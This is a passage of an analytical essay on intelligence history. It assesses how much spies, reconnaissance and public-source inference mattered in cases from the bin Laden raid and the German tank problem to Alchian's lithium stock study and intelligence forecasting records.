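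Friedman and Zeckhauser would not weight the estimates equally. They would discount the lowest, which came from a "Red Team" assigned to argue against the evidence, and they note that the team leader may have been too attached to his own case. Averaging also works only when everyone has the same evidence. If one analyst had known only about the voice match and another only about the hidden family, the two clues together would have justified a higher figure than either analyst gave. Obama's 50/50 was therefore probably too low. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that he gave the pessimists too much weight, as people tend to do when odds are unclear, or fell back on even odds because the question was complicated.

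*The Point Of Probabilities*, on the economist John Kay's website, argues instead that Obama was only recognising that he had to decide without knowing, not estimating a probability. That fits Obama's remark that the probabilities "disguised uncertainty". But he still had to judge whether the chance was good enough to justify a raid, and he would have judged a 5 per cent chance differently. The difference between 50 and 69 per cent mattered only if his threshold for acting lay between them, and he ordered the raid believing the chance was 50 per cent.

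Friedman and Zeckhauser more usefully propose that analysts also say how far their estimate might move if the president waited. In one of their hypothetical cases, there is a 70 per cent chance that bin Laden is in the house. Another month of collection has a 35 per cent chance of proving that he is there, a 15 per cent chance of proving that he is not, and a 50 per cent chance of changing nothing. Waiting would then halve the risk of raiding the wrong house, from 30 per cent to 15. If a mistaken raid would be as bad as a successful one is good, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of bin Laden leaving during the month is below about one in five (0.15 divided by 0.70). By April 2011, however, the agencies may have had almost nothing left to try, in which case waiting would have added risk and very little information.

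### The raid

The White House had considered bombing the compound but thought it too risky, particularly if bin Laden was not there. Bombing might also have destroyed proof of his presence. On 29 April Obama authorised a raid by special forces, who killed bin Laden in the early hours of 2 May. Officials said that a woman in the compound had named him, that specialists had matched his face to photographs and that his DNA matched that of relatives. Al-Qaeda acknowledged his death within days, which independently corroborated the American account.

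The raid also yielded papers and computer files showing that bin Laden had still been giving al-Qaeda strategic and tactical instructions, although he was cut off from most of its members. This corrected an earlier judgement about his role that analysts could hardly have tested from outside.

### The dispute over coercive interrogation

On 4 May 2011 Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, told senators that "clearly the tipoff on the couriers came from those interviews", meaning the questioning of CIA prisoners. The agency had used waterboarding, sleep deprivation and other coercive methods on many of them. On 5 May it sent the senators a chart of 12 prisoners who had linked al-Kuwaiti to bin Laden. It said that all 12 had been in its custody and that it had used coercion on nine.

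The Senate committee disputed this on the basis of dates. No CIA prisoner said anything about al-Kuwaiti in 2002, when the agency was already pursuing him. Five of the 12 had given their information before the CIA held them, and five of the nine had done so before the CIA coerced them. Of the other four, three gave accounts that the CIA itself judged fabricated, and Abu Zubaydah only speculated, in 2005. Ghul had talked freely from the start, and one CIA officer recalled that he "sang like a tweetie bird". The committee found that he added nothing of substance about al-Kuwaiti after the CIA moved him to another prison and coerced him.

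The CIA replied that the committee overrated the early reports. Many people had known bin Laden before he went into hiding, and the agency thought Riyadh was describing a meeting from before September 2001. It said Ammar al-Baluchi, a prisoner it had coerced in May 2003, was the first to reveal that al-Kuwaiti carried bin Laden's messages. It also said Ghul gave more specific information after coercion, describing a letter that al-Kuwaiti had delivered in late 2003.

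The CIA has a point about the early reports, which made al-Kuwaiti one suspect among many. Its two examples are less convincing. Al-Baluchi said during his interrogation that he had invented information the day before, and in 2004 he withdrew the claim that al-Kuwaiti was a courier. He had also talked about al-Kuwaiti in foreign custody before the CIA coerced him. The committee cites a 2007 CIA report for its finding that Ghul had mentioned the late-2003 message before coercion. The committee worked mostly from the detention programme's records, without direct access to the CIA's other intelligence files, but this would tend to make it miss other sources of the lead rather than invent them.

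The evidence therefore supports the committee's account of where the lead came from. It is harder to say whether the CIA would have found bin Laden without any of the coerced statements, and the agency says this is "impossible to know in hindsight".

Coercion also did not make denials easier to interpret. In 2004 an informant said that Janat Gul, a facilitator in Pakistan, knew of a plot to attack the United States before the presidential election. Gul denied it. His interrogators called this a "strong resistance posture" and used coercion. The informant later admitted inventing the meeting at which he claimed to have learned of the plot. Interrogators had treated Gul's apparently true denial much as they treated Mohammed's false one, and could tell the two apart only with evidence from other sources.

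### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American special forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in Caracas. Finding him was a different problem from finding bin Laden. Everyone knew roughly where Maduro was, but he moved between residences, and the troops needed to know where he would be on the night of the raid.

A small CIA team had been in Venezuela since August studying Maduro's habits, a source told Axios (*How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded*, 2026). Reuters reported that the CIA also had an agent close to Maduro who could pinpoint his location during the operation (*How the US captured Venezuelan President Maduro*, The Fiji Times). According to CBS News, a source inside the government helped the US track him, along with satellites or aircraft and intercepted communications (*CIA source helped US track Maduro's location*, The Star,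 2026). CNN reported a similar source (republished by RNZ, 2026). All these accounts rest on unnamed people, who may have been the same few officials, so their agreement is weaker corroboration than it looks.

In September Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that without cyber operations the agency could not have helped the troops to locate Maduro and seize him within four minutes of landing (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro*). He did not explain how the hacking had revealed the location, according to Defense One (2026). He was speaking at a cybersecurity conference about the CIA's decision to give its cyber operators higher status, so he had a reason to stress their part. Both accounts could be true if the hackers and the agent each supplied some of the information. Either way, the Americans had a source in Caracas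 that could report where their target was while the helicopters were on their way, which they never had in Abbottabad.

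## Secrets worked out without spies

A few people have worked out closely guarded secrets without inside agents or overhead reconnaissance. Their successes are the best evidence that good reasoning can replace access to a secret, but the strength of that evidence depends on the information each of them had.

### The missing papers on fission

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, one of the two discoverers of spontaneous fission, was a senior lieutenant in the Red Army. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Museum records that he wrote to Kurchatov and Stalin that year in support of nuclear research.

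Flerov's own discovery had also met with silence. Igor Golovin, a colleague of Kurchatov quoted on the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books, said the complete lack of an American response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing the bomb.

A missing article is evidence only if somebody would otherwise have published it. Physicists had published many papers on fission in 1939, so Flerov knew how much to expect. He still had to consider innocent explanations, such as physicists moving to radar work. Suppose he thought there was a 95 per cent chance that the journals would carry nothing on fission if the Allies had a secret programme, and a 10 per cent chance if they had none. The silence would then have had a likelihood ratio of 9.5 in favour of a secret programme. He was right about the cause, because American physicists had begun withholding their fission papers in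 1940.

He could not tell from the silence which methods the Allies were using or how far they had got. The silence may also have made little difference, because spies' reports from London had been reaching Moscow since 1941. According to Scientific Russia, Flerov came back from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

American physicists also drew conclusions about a rival from indirect evidence, and they were mostly wrong. German scientists had made important advances in fission in the late 1930s, and Germany had since seized laboratories across Europe, so many Americans feared that Germany was ahead in the race for the bomb. McDonnell (2020) points out in *Spying on the Nazi and Soviet Bombs* that the Americans could be confident Germany was not building one only after Allied troops had reached its scientists and laboratories.

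### Three physicists and a library

Whether and how a nuclear bomb can work are facts of nature, so physicists can discover them without spies. Two physicists at an institute in Ukraine described such a bomb in a letter and proposed that the Soviet Union start making nuclear weapons. According to the University of Maryland's digital archive, which holds the letter, the two did not know about the secret Western work of the same period.

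In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested whether a few capable physicists who were unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could design one using only unclassified material. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown number of countries that might follow France, the fourth to test a bomb.

The laboratory chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) says that they had little or no experience of nuclear physics. The laboratory expected the work to take one year, but it took nearly three, though the physicists worked part-time and put in only about three person-years in total. They finished their report in December 1966, and the laboratory held a "hypothetical test"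 of their implosion bomb design the following April.

In January 2025, the National Security Archive published newly declassified papers on the experiment, which show how hard the laboratory tried to keep its own secrets out of it. The physicists had to avoid classified information and could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because a designer's raised eyebrow might have revealed to them that they were on the right track. But they still worked inside a weapons laboratory, and censors have removed the section of their report on possible leaks.

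James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the report, told the three beginners that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the one at Hiroshima. Nobody built the bomb, so this was an expert's opinion, not a measurement. But Frank and his colleagues could compare the design with many real tests, and the laboratory had no obvious reason to flatter them.

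The physicists had large advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos. They knew a bomb could be built, they had two decades of published research, and they could use Livermore's computers. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. The three believed their design was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

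Their success supports Wellerstein's view that design is the smaller part of building a bomb. A contributor to their report thought that producing the plutonium would be the main expense. Frank thought that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that most technical people would find understanding much harder to pass on.

The experiment is the clearest case of people working out a guarded secret by reasoning, but they did not have to find out anything about a particular country's weapons. A foreign government could not have learned from their bomb what was in the American arsenal.

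### Lithium and the stock market

Armen Alchian was an economist at RAND, a research institute that did military work. He and his fellow economists wondered which metal was essential to the new hydrogen bomb, but RAND's physicists rightly refused to tell them. Alchian looked up in a Commerce Department yearbook which companies produced the candidates, including lithium, beryllium and thorium, and then followed their share prices. Shares in the Lithium Corporation of America rose sharply while the others barely moved. He circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", and within days the head of RAND made him withdraw it.

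Alchian reasoned that a government that needs a large amount of a metal will make the metal's producers richer, and that investors who hear of this will buy their shares. The share price can then reveal the secret even if nobody publishes it. His search was also much easier than that of the analysts looking for missiles in Cuba, because choosing among four equally likely metals takes only 2 bits of evidence.

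The memorandum is lost, so the story depends on what Alchian remembered decades later. In one account he said the shares rose from two or three dollars in August to about $13 in December, and that he wrote the memorandum in January, before a successful test in February. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, collected the actual prices and repeated the study around Castle Bravo, the first American test of a bomb fuelled with a lithium compound. The test was in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, which was still 28 February in Washington.

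| Date | Lithium Corporation share price |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 1953 | $3.50 |
| 31 December 1953 | $5.125 |
| 26 February 1954, the last trading day before the test | $8.875 |
| 23 March 1954 | $13.125 |
| 30 December 1954 | $28.75 |

The shares rose before the test, and in March they outperformed those of three producers of other candidate metals. But they did not reach $13 until three weeks after the test. Alchian either wrote later than he remembered or remembered the wrong price. If he wrote in January, he had seen a much smaller rise than the one he described.

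Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tested the rise in late 1953 more formally, using the first seven months of the year to estimate how the shares normally behaved. The gains from mid-November to mid-December were too large to attribute easily to chance. The result is fragile, however, and weakens if the baseline ends in June. If the baseline also includes April to December 1954, the gains generally do not pass the test until the end of March, after the explosion.

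Investors also had ordinary reasons to buy the shares. On 30 November the company reported a profit of $113,071 for the first nine months of 1953, up from $16,446 a year earlier, and makers of greases and ceramics were using more lithium. Struby notes that the unusual gains began before the report, but thinks investors may have traded on early knowledge of it.

Lithium was not much of a secret by then, either. *Popular Science* had suggested in 1952 that it might be used in hydrogen bombs. According to Newhard's timeline, the *Wall Street Journal* on 28 January 1954 called it the key to "a new top-secret hydrogen bomb". Newhard thinks few people outside a small circle of scientists knew what was in the Bravo device. That is probably true, but a newspaper reader could have made a good guess without following share prices.

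Alchian's answer was correct, and he used only public information, but he may have depended indirectly on inside sources. Newhard suggests that people with private knowledge may have been buying shares before the test, in which case the price reflected leaked information. The secret would have been of little use to Moscow, because Soviet physicists had tested a bomb containing the same lithium compound in August 1953.

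### German tanks

Allied intelligence had many conflicting reports on German war production. Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie, who worked on the problem during the war, recall in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947) that an analyst could find a report to support any output figure for any factory. Analysts therefore chose whatever figures seemed reasonable, which after the German victories in Poland and France were very high ones.

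In early 1943 a group at the American embassy in London began to study the markings on captured German equipment. German manufacturers numbered their products to trace faults and supply the right spare parts. The group started with about 2,000 tyres, which the British had collected from aircraft shot down over Britain and from supply dumps in North Africa. They had to work out how each firm coded the date. Dunlop, for instance, used the twelve letters of "Dunlop Arbeit", spelled backwards, for the months. Other methods had put German output at around a million tyres a month. The group estimated 175,500 a month for early 1943, and German records later gave an average of 186,100 for that year.

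They then turned to tanks. In the textbook version of their problem, a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an army captures some of them at random. If it has captured *k* tanks and the highest number among them is *m*, the best estimate of the total is

N = m + m/k − 1

Suppose the army captures four tanks and the highest number is 60. The estimate is 60 + 15 − 1 = 74. The army has not seen 56 of the numbers below 60, and the four captured tanks divide these into four gaps averaging 14 numbers each. The gap above the highest captured number is probably about as long, so the estimate adds 14 to 60.

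In practice, the serial numbers had gaps. German authorities gave each manufacturer blocks of numbers, and a new model always started a new block of 100, so some numbers at the end of a block never appeared on a tank. Among the Mark II tanks in the analysts' sample, 42 per cent of the numbers fell in the lowest quarter of a block and only 10 per cent in the highest, and the analysts used the difference to estimate how many numbers the factories had skipped. *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement* (2022) observes that the assumption of random capture was also tenuous. Aircraft tyres, for example, made up nearly 60 per cent of the tyre sample but only 15 per cent of tyre production, because so many had come from aircraft shot down over Britain.

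Simon (2023), in *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem*, gives the results for three months:

| Month | Conventional intelligence | Serial numbers | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 1,000 | 169 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 1,550 | 244 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 1,550 | 327 | 342 |

The conventional estimate for August 1942 was about four and a half times the true figure, while the statistical one was within 5 per cent of it. The statistical estimate for June 1940 was 39 per cent too high, but still far better than the conventional one. All three statistical estimates were of past production, because the group did not start work until 1943.

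*Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021) presents the problem as a contest between statistics and spies. This is somewhat unfair to the spies, because the conventional estimates also relied on extrapolating from pre-war data and British or American experience, so some of the error came from reasoning with too little evidence. The statisticians had better evidence. Their first tank study used about 1,200 chassis numbers, some from captured tanks but most from captured documents, such as the tanks' log books and the records of repair depots. Their analysis therefore depended on an army first capturing this material from the Germans.

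Analysts could learn a lot from a piece of enemy equipment once they had it to examine. Shortly before the Normandy landings, rumours that Germany was making large numbers of Mark V, or Panther, tanks worried Allied commanders. The Allies had two Panthers in Britain, and analysts used the mould numbers on the rubber tyres of their wheels to estimate how many moulds the makers had. After asking British manufacturers how many tyres a mould could produce, they calculated that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month by February 1944, close to the true figure of 276.

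The method also produced a misleading result. Markings on the parts of V-1 flying bombs showed production rising steeply, which did not fit the number of bombs the Germans were launching. The analysts were right that parts production was rising, but they learned only later that a shortage of sheet metal was holding up the assembly of complete bombs.

The Allies had heard that Germany was short of ammunition, which would have made the factories a good target for bombers. Every round carried its assembly date, so the analysts could measure how long ammunition spent in storage before the army used it. They found that stocks were mostly ample, and Ruggles and Brodie say this helped persuade the Allies not to target the industry. They were describing their own work, but their estimates agree well enough with the German records to make the claim believable.

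### Dust from the first Soviet test

On 1 July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could not build an atomic bomb before the middle of 1951. Eight weeks later the Soviet Union exploded one. The estimate had depended on Soviet stocks of plutonium, about which the CIA's analysts knew very little.

Washington learned of the test after an American WB-29 aircraft, sampling the atmosphere between Japan and Alaska on 3 September, picked up radioactive material. O'Daly calls the discovery accidental, but the crew was there to take samples, so luck probably affected how soon the Americans found the material more than whether they found it.

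Scientists then concluded from the elements in the dust that it was artificial. Further flights, including one from Britain, confirmed that it had not come from an American test, which left the Soviet Union as the likely source. The scientists also worked out the probable date and place of the explosion from the radioactive material and the weather.

A laboratory can date a nuclear explosion from its dust because the products of the explosion decay at different rates. Suppose an explosion leaves two products in known proportions, one with a half-life of 10 days and the other with a half-life of 40. The ratio of the first to the second halves about every 13 days, so the laboratory can measure it and calculate how long ago the explosion took place. Meteorologists can then trace the winds back over that time.

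The discovery needed both collection and analysis. No one inside the Soviet Union reported the test to the Americans or the British, and interpreting the filter required knowledge of nuclear chemistry. But chemists could not have worked out the date without the dust. McDonnell makes a similar point about the failure to predict the test. The historian Houghton, whose book McDonnell was reviewing, blamed the way Washington had organised its atomic intelligence after the war. McDonnell thinks the main reason was that the Americans could not question Soviet scientists or visit their laboratories, as they had done in Germany.

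### What inference could reach

People had most success without spies when they were looking for a fact of nature or a total. The Livermore physicists could check their ideas against published research on how matter behaves. Evidence of a total turns up in many places, and each piece helps improve the estimate. In the 74-tank example, an estimate from four captured tanks would typically be wrong by about 15, and an estimate from 16 tanks by about 4. But even a thousand serial numbers would not show where a particular tank was or when the Germans planned to use it.

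Analysts have sometimes worked out secrets without spies. When a German V-2 rocket came down in Sweden before the attacks on London began, the Allies flew its parts to England. One large component had a tiny inspector's stamp with the number 109. The analysts had seen the same stamp on heavy shells, and they traced the markings on those shells through their files to Polte, a firm in Magdeburg. After the war they learned that Polte had made the part. They were able to deduce this one location because earlier collectors had filed thousands of markings that seemed trivial at the time.

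Past dates are also easier to infer than future ones. Analysts could date an explosion from the dust collected in September 1949, but a future attack has not yet left any such evidence. Intentions are even harder to infer, and McCone's correct hunch about Cuba did not persuade his own analysts. Flerov and Alchian had an easier task than inferring an intention, because the American government had already acted on its decisions by silencing physicists and buying lithium.

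Flerov and Alchian used public sources, whereas the tank analysts needed an army to collect their evidence and the chemists needed an aircraft. All of them depended on evidence that somebody had collected about their target, even if it was only a set of journals. The Livermore physicists needed no such evidence because they had no target.

These successes are also a biased sample, because people remember the economist who picked lithium and nobody has a reason to tell the story of one who picked beryllium. Without a count of the failures, a handful of correct inferences is not enough to estimate how often such reasoning works.

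A government that knows how its secrets can be inferred can also try to prevent the inference. The Americans could have gone on publishing harmless papers on fission. The Germans replaced the makers' names on their tanks with codes after 1940, though Krupp's factory in Magdeburg only filed its name off the old plates and stamped the code in its place. When the West announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949, it withheld the date and place so that Moscow would not learn how much the West could detect. O'Daly thinks Moscow probably already knew that the Allies had found out about the test. Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who dealt with the CIA in Washington, was working for the KGB.

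## How often access was decisive

Historians can show that a spy's report or a photograph sometimes changed a decision, but they have no reliable count of how often. Such a count would be hard to make even if every archive were open.

### What a count would need

Counting how often access was decisive requires a defined set of cases, and wars, crises and formal estimates would each give a different answer. Sherman Kent's office must have produced about a thousand estimates while he ran it, and historians still argue about only a handful. A fair sample would include the hundreds of forgotten estimates, as well as questions that governments handled well enough without secret information.

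The count would also need a fixed rule for calling a secret decisive and a counterfactual for each case, and the result depends on what the counterfactual removes. Without the U-2 flight of 14 October 1962, a later flight would probably have found the missiles in Cuba, but without any aerial photographs Kennedy could hardly have announced a blockade based on agents' reports alone. Two historians who agreed on every fact could therefore disagree about whether the photographs changed the course of the crisis or only the timing of the discovery.

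### How cases come to light

Intelligence services hide their successes to protect the channels that produced them. For almost thirty years after the Second World War, Britain concealed that it had read German Enigma messages, so a generation of historians explained the war without knowing this. When services do release files, they tend to choose flattering ones, as Russia's did with its atomic documents in 1992.

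Intelligence failures receive more scrutiny than successes. Official commissions questioned witnesses and read secret files after the 1973 war and the invasion of Iraq, but governments rarely appoint a commission to study a correct estimate. Correct deductions attract even less attention, because they often look obvious once events confirm them. A warning that prevents an attack can look like a mistake because no attack follows. Nobody knows whether Israel's expensive alert in the spring of 1973 helped persuade Sadat to postpone his war.

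These effects can distort a count in either direction. Suppose access was decisive in 5 of every 100 cases. If decisive cases were six times as likely as others to become public, the ratio of decisive to other cases among those known would be 30 to 95, and about 24 per cent of known cases would be decisive. If secrecy made decisive cases only half as likely to become public, the figure would be under 3 per cent.

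Many scholars and officials think that critics of American intelligence generalise from a few notorious errors. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, point out that nobody can check this, because American agencies do not systematically score their estimates. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, say that most intelligence organisations do not do so either.

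### Historians on intelligence in war

The British military historian John Keegan argued in *Intelligence in War* (2003) that intelligence seldom decides wars. A review on the CIA's website quotes his conclusion that "it is force, not fraud or forethought, that counts". The reviewer thought this neither original nor controversial. David Kahn, the historian of codebreaking, had called intelligence "a secondary factor in war" in 1991, and the reviewer could think of no working historian of intelligence who disagreed.

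American codebreakers had discovered where and when the Japanese fleet would appear at Midway in June 1942, the historian Raymond Carr explains in his *Spectator* review of Keegan's book. Keegan still would not call the battle a complete intelligence victory, partly because a chance sighting of a Japanese destroyer led American dive-bombers to the carriers.

Without the decrypts, the American carriers would probably not have been waiting near Midway, and without the lucky sighting of a Japanese destroyer, the bombers might have turned back. Keegan was asking whether intelligence was enough to win, and it almost never is. But something can be decisive without being enough, so the decrypts were probably decisive at Midway, as were the pilots and the destroyer sighting. A Hoover Institution review makes the harsher criticism that Keegan's conclusions do not follow from his own findings.

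Kahn set out his fuller theory in a 2001 essay, also available in Turkish (Kahn 2002, *İstihbaratın Tarihsel Teorisi*). He held that intelligence is essential to defence but not to attack. An attacker chooses the time and place and can win by force without knowing much about the enemy, while a defender needs to discover the attacker's choice to respond to it. The theory fits Israel in 1973 and the Americans at Midway well. It fits raids much less well, since the troops sent to Abbottabad and Caracas could not have attacked without knowing where their target was. Russia's march on Kyiv is also a poor fit because it failed partly through its planners' misjudgement of the defenders.

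In *Intelligence Power in Peace and War* (1996), Michael Herman, a British intelligence official who became a scholar, thought that interception and imagery had supplied far more of the West's Cold War intelligence than agents had, though an agent occasionally supplied something unique. Emptywheel's blog post *Why Has the Intelligence Community Missed So Many Digital Bales of Hay?* quotes the Washington Post on slides from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. In 2012, according to the slides, the president's daily intelligence briefing cited data from PRISM, a programme that drew on American internet companies, in 1,477 items. Officials therefore used PRISM heavily, but an item in a briefing may change nothing. Emptywheel complains that the agencies failed in 2011 to understand the Arab uprisings, which people were organising in public.

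Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in a 1978 article that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence is usually ambiguous, leaders are busy and attached to their policies, and each reform has drawbacks. A service that warns more readily, for instance, raises more false alarms. Betts thought the worst mistakes came most often from the leaders who received intelligence, and seldom from the people who collected it. Stalin, who dismissed warnings of the German invasion in 1941, is an obvious example. If Betts is right, more spies would help less often than spy services suppose. But failures in which the evidence was already in the files are the easiest to study, so they are probably overrepresented among the examples.

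### Stolen technology in East Germany

Economists have measured the effect of one large espionage programme, run by East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi. The service kept a database of the scientific and technical material its informants sent from the West, and the database survived the fall of the regime by luck. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it to test whether industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with their West German counterparts.

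Between 1968 and 1989 the Stasi recorded 189,725 items from 2,968 informants and tagged each with keywords. In their working paper, the economists Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used the keywords to assign the items to 16 industrial sectors. For each sector they calculated *total factor productivity*, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They then compared changes in the productivity gap between the two Germanies with earlier inflows of stolen information, allowing for each country's own patenting and the size of the gap at the start.

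They estimate that without the espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. If the East had reached 35 per cent of the western level, for example, it would have reached only about 30 per cent without the espionage. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022), a think tank's summary, instead reports that the gap would have been 13 per cent larger, which is a different quantity.

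The Stasi might have sent spies into industries that the government was about to favour anyway, in which case productivity would have risen without them. Glitz and Meyersson tested for this by using only information from informants who were already active when the period began, and separately by looking at what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. The stolen information also had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if East Germany did not share it with those countries.

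A few high-quality items produced most of the benefit, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how much they mattered. The median informant supplied four items, while one at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344. The gains were largest in sectors that were already close to the West German level, much as Kurchatov's physicists could use stolen papers because of their own earlier work.

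Espionage seems to have displaced some of East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis considered the programme a failure because the secrecy of spying clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson found evidence of the displacement but still judged the programme worthwhile. Even so, the East German economy remained far behind until the state ceased to exist in 1990. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, adds that East Germany's planned economy and the Western trade embargo make it risky to apply the results elsewhere.

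*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) examines 164 publicly known attempts to steal secrets from American companies. Thieves delivered the information in 126 cases and failed in 38, so the economists could compare successes with failures, which historians of wars can almost never do. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue was about 40 per cent lower than the trend among other firms in its industry would predict. Failed thefts had no such effect. The two groups of firms looked similar before the thefts, which is some evidence against the possibility that firms with poor security were both easier to rob and more likely to decline anyway. Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge that they could study only thefts that somebody had detected and reported. More damaging thefts probably come to light more often, so the average theft may do less harm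 than their figure suggests.

### Forecasts made with secrets

Forecasting records should show whether access to secrets makes analysts more accurate. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90 per cent forecast of an event that happens scores 0.01.

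*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) assessed 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The forecasts came from a unit that advised the government on the Middle East and Africa (Yirka, 2014, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*). The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and the probabilities they gave were close to how often the events occurred. Senior analysts did better than junior ones.

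Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, thought that many of the questions were easy. The analysts could answer more than half of them almost perfectly, and 96 per cent concerned events less than a year away. The Canadian magazine Policy Options gives the example of a forecast that two countries were "very unlikely" to launch an offensive war within six months. Most countries do not start a war in any given six months. Mandel and Barnes also did not compare the analysts with forecasters who lacked secret information, so their result does not show how much of the accuracy came from secrets.

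Average scores also hide the cases in which a stolen secret matters most. If an analyst puts the chance of war at 1 per cent every month for ten years, and war breaks out in one of the 120 months, the average score is about 0.008, which is excellent. A spy's report that raised the forecast to 95 per cent in the right month would improve the average by only 0.008, although it might save the country. Tetlock and Mellers similarly remark that analysts who were wrong only once, about World War III, should not expect public praise.

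### The "30 per cent better" claim

Many writers have claimed that amateur forecasters using public information beat intelligence analysts with secret information by 30 per cent. The claim seems to have first appeared on 1 November 2013, in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed*. The column discussed a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which had recruited thousands of volunteers. Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better" than the average for analysts who could read intercepts, citing a participant in the project.

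The following July, Tetlock and Mellers called this a "notable upset" in a scientific journal and cited Ignatius. They were therefore citing a newspaper for a claim that had come from their own project, much as the Germans and Americans had each taken the other's confidence in Curveball as corroboration.

Later writers credited the figure to a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and his colleagues. But Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, executives of the company that grew out of the project, point out that fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when the column appeared. They do not know what Ignatius had seen.

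Goldstein's team compared the project's forecasts with a prediction market in which cleared American analysts traded on the same 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The analysts' market had an error score of about 0.23, and the project's best method scored 0.15, which is 34.7 per cent lower. The tournament added up the squared errors on every possible answer, so a forecast of 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question would have scored 0.5.

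technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by a research consultancy, explains why this does not support the popular claim. The winning method was a formula that gave more weight to volunteers with good records and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. That can help when people hold different pieces of evidence, because their average is then too cautious. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market, and the volunteers' own prediction market did about as well as it. Much of the advantage therefore probably came from the way the project combined the forecasts.

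The formula also drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen "superforecasters", the top 2 per cent whom the project picked each year. The reviewers first wrote that the superforecasters beat the analysts, but corrected this after readers objected. Goldstein's team also chose the best method after seeing the results, though several other methods came within 2 per cent of it.

Surprisingly, analysts with secret information did no better than volunteers using the same kind of market. Christian Ruhl, a researcher who commented on the review, suggested that many analysts had been forecasting outside their own subjects, some of them perhaps as a break from work. He also cited experiments in which people gave secret information more weight than public information just because it was secret. Analysts with a clearance also may not have seen the relevant report, as most of the CIA's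 Poland analysts never saw Kukliński's reports.

The tournament's organisers needed questions whose answers everyone could eventually check, so they asked mostly about future public events. Many of these were still undecided, and a spy could not have helped much to predict them. The results are therefore some evidence that secrets add little to forecasts of such events, but almost no evidence about whether secrets help to find a missile site.

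*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) found that a prediction market among analysts was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. But the reports used phrases such as "likely", so other analysts had to read them and estimate the probabilities implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (Mandel, 2019) objected that readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also extracted more accurate forecasts from the reports. The correlation was 0.98, though there were only five readers. Their estimates may therefore have reflected their own opinions rather than what the reports said.

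Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) describe how American intelligence agencies sponsored two forecasting systems between 2010 and 2020 but struggled to use the results in their regular reports. Giving the same analysts the same questions with and without secret reports would measure the value of access more directly, but nobody has published such a test.

### Grading the cases

The table grades each channel by whether removing it alone would have changed the timing, the decision or the outcome. "Unproven" means the evidence does not settle whether removing it would have changed any of these.

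| Case | Kind of fact | Channel | Could inference have reached it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1942–49 | Fact of nature, plus hidden Allied choices | Agents | The design, yes; the Allied choices, no | Timing, probably by less than two years |
| German invasion of the Soviet Union, 1941 | Intention | Agents in Berlin and Tokyo | The danger, yes; the date, no | None, because Stalin did not believe them |
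| Japan's neutrality, 1941 | Intention | Richard Sorge | Partly | Unproven |
| German tank output | Hidden fact | Captured markings and documents | Yes, from the markings | Unproven |
| Allied landing site, 1944 | Intention | Controlled agents, reporting falsely | Partly | Decision (German troop movements), probably |
| First Soviet atomic test, 1949 | Hidden fact | Air samples | Only from the dust | Timing, at least |
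| Missile sites in Cuba, 1962 | Hidden fact | Aerial photographs | No | Decision |
| Where in Cuba to look | Hidden fact | Agents and refugees | No | Timing, by days or weeks |
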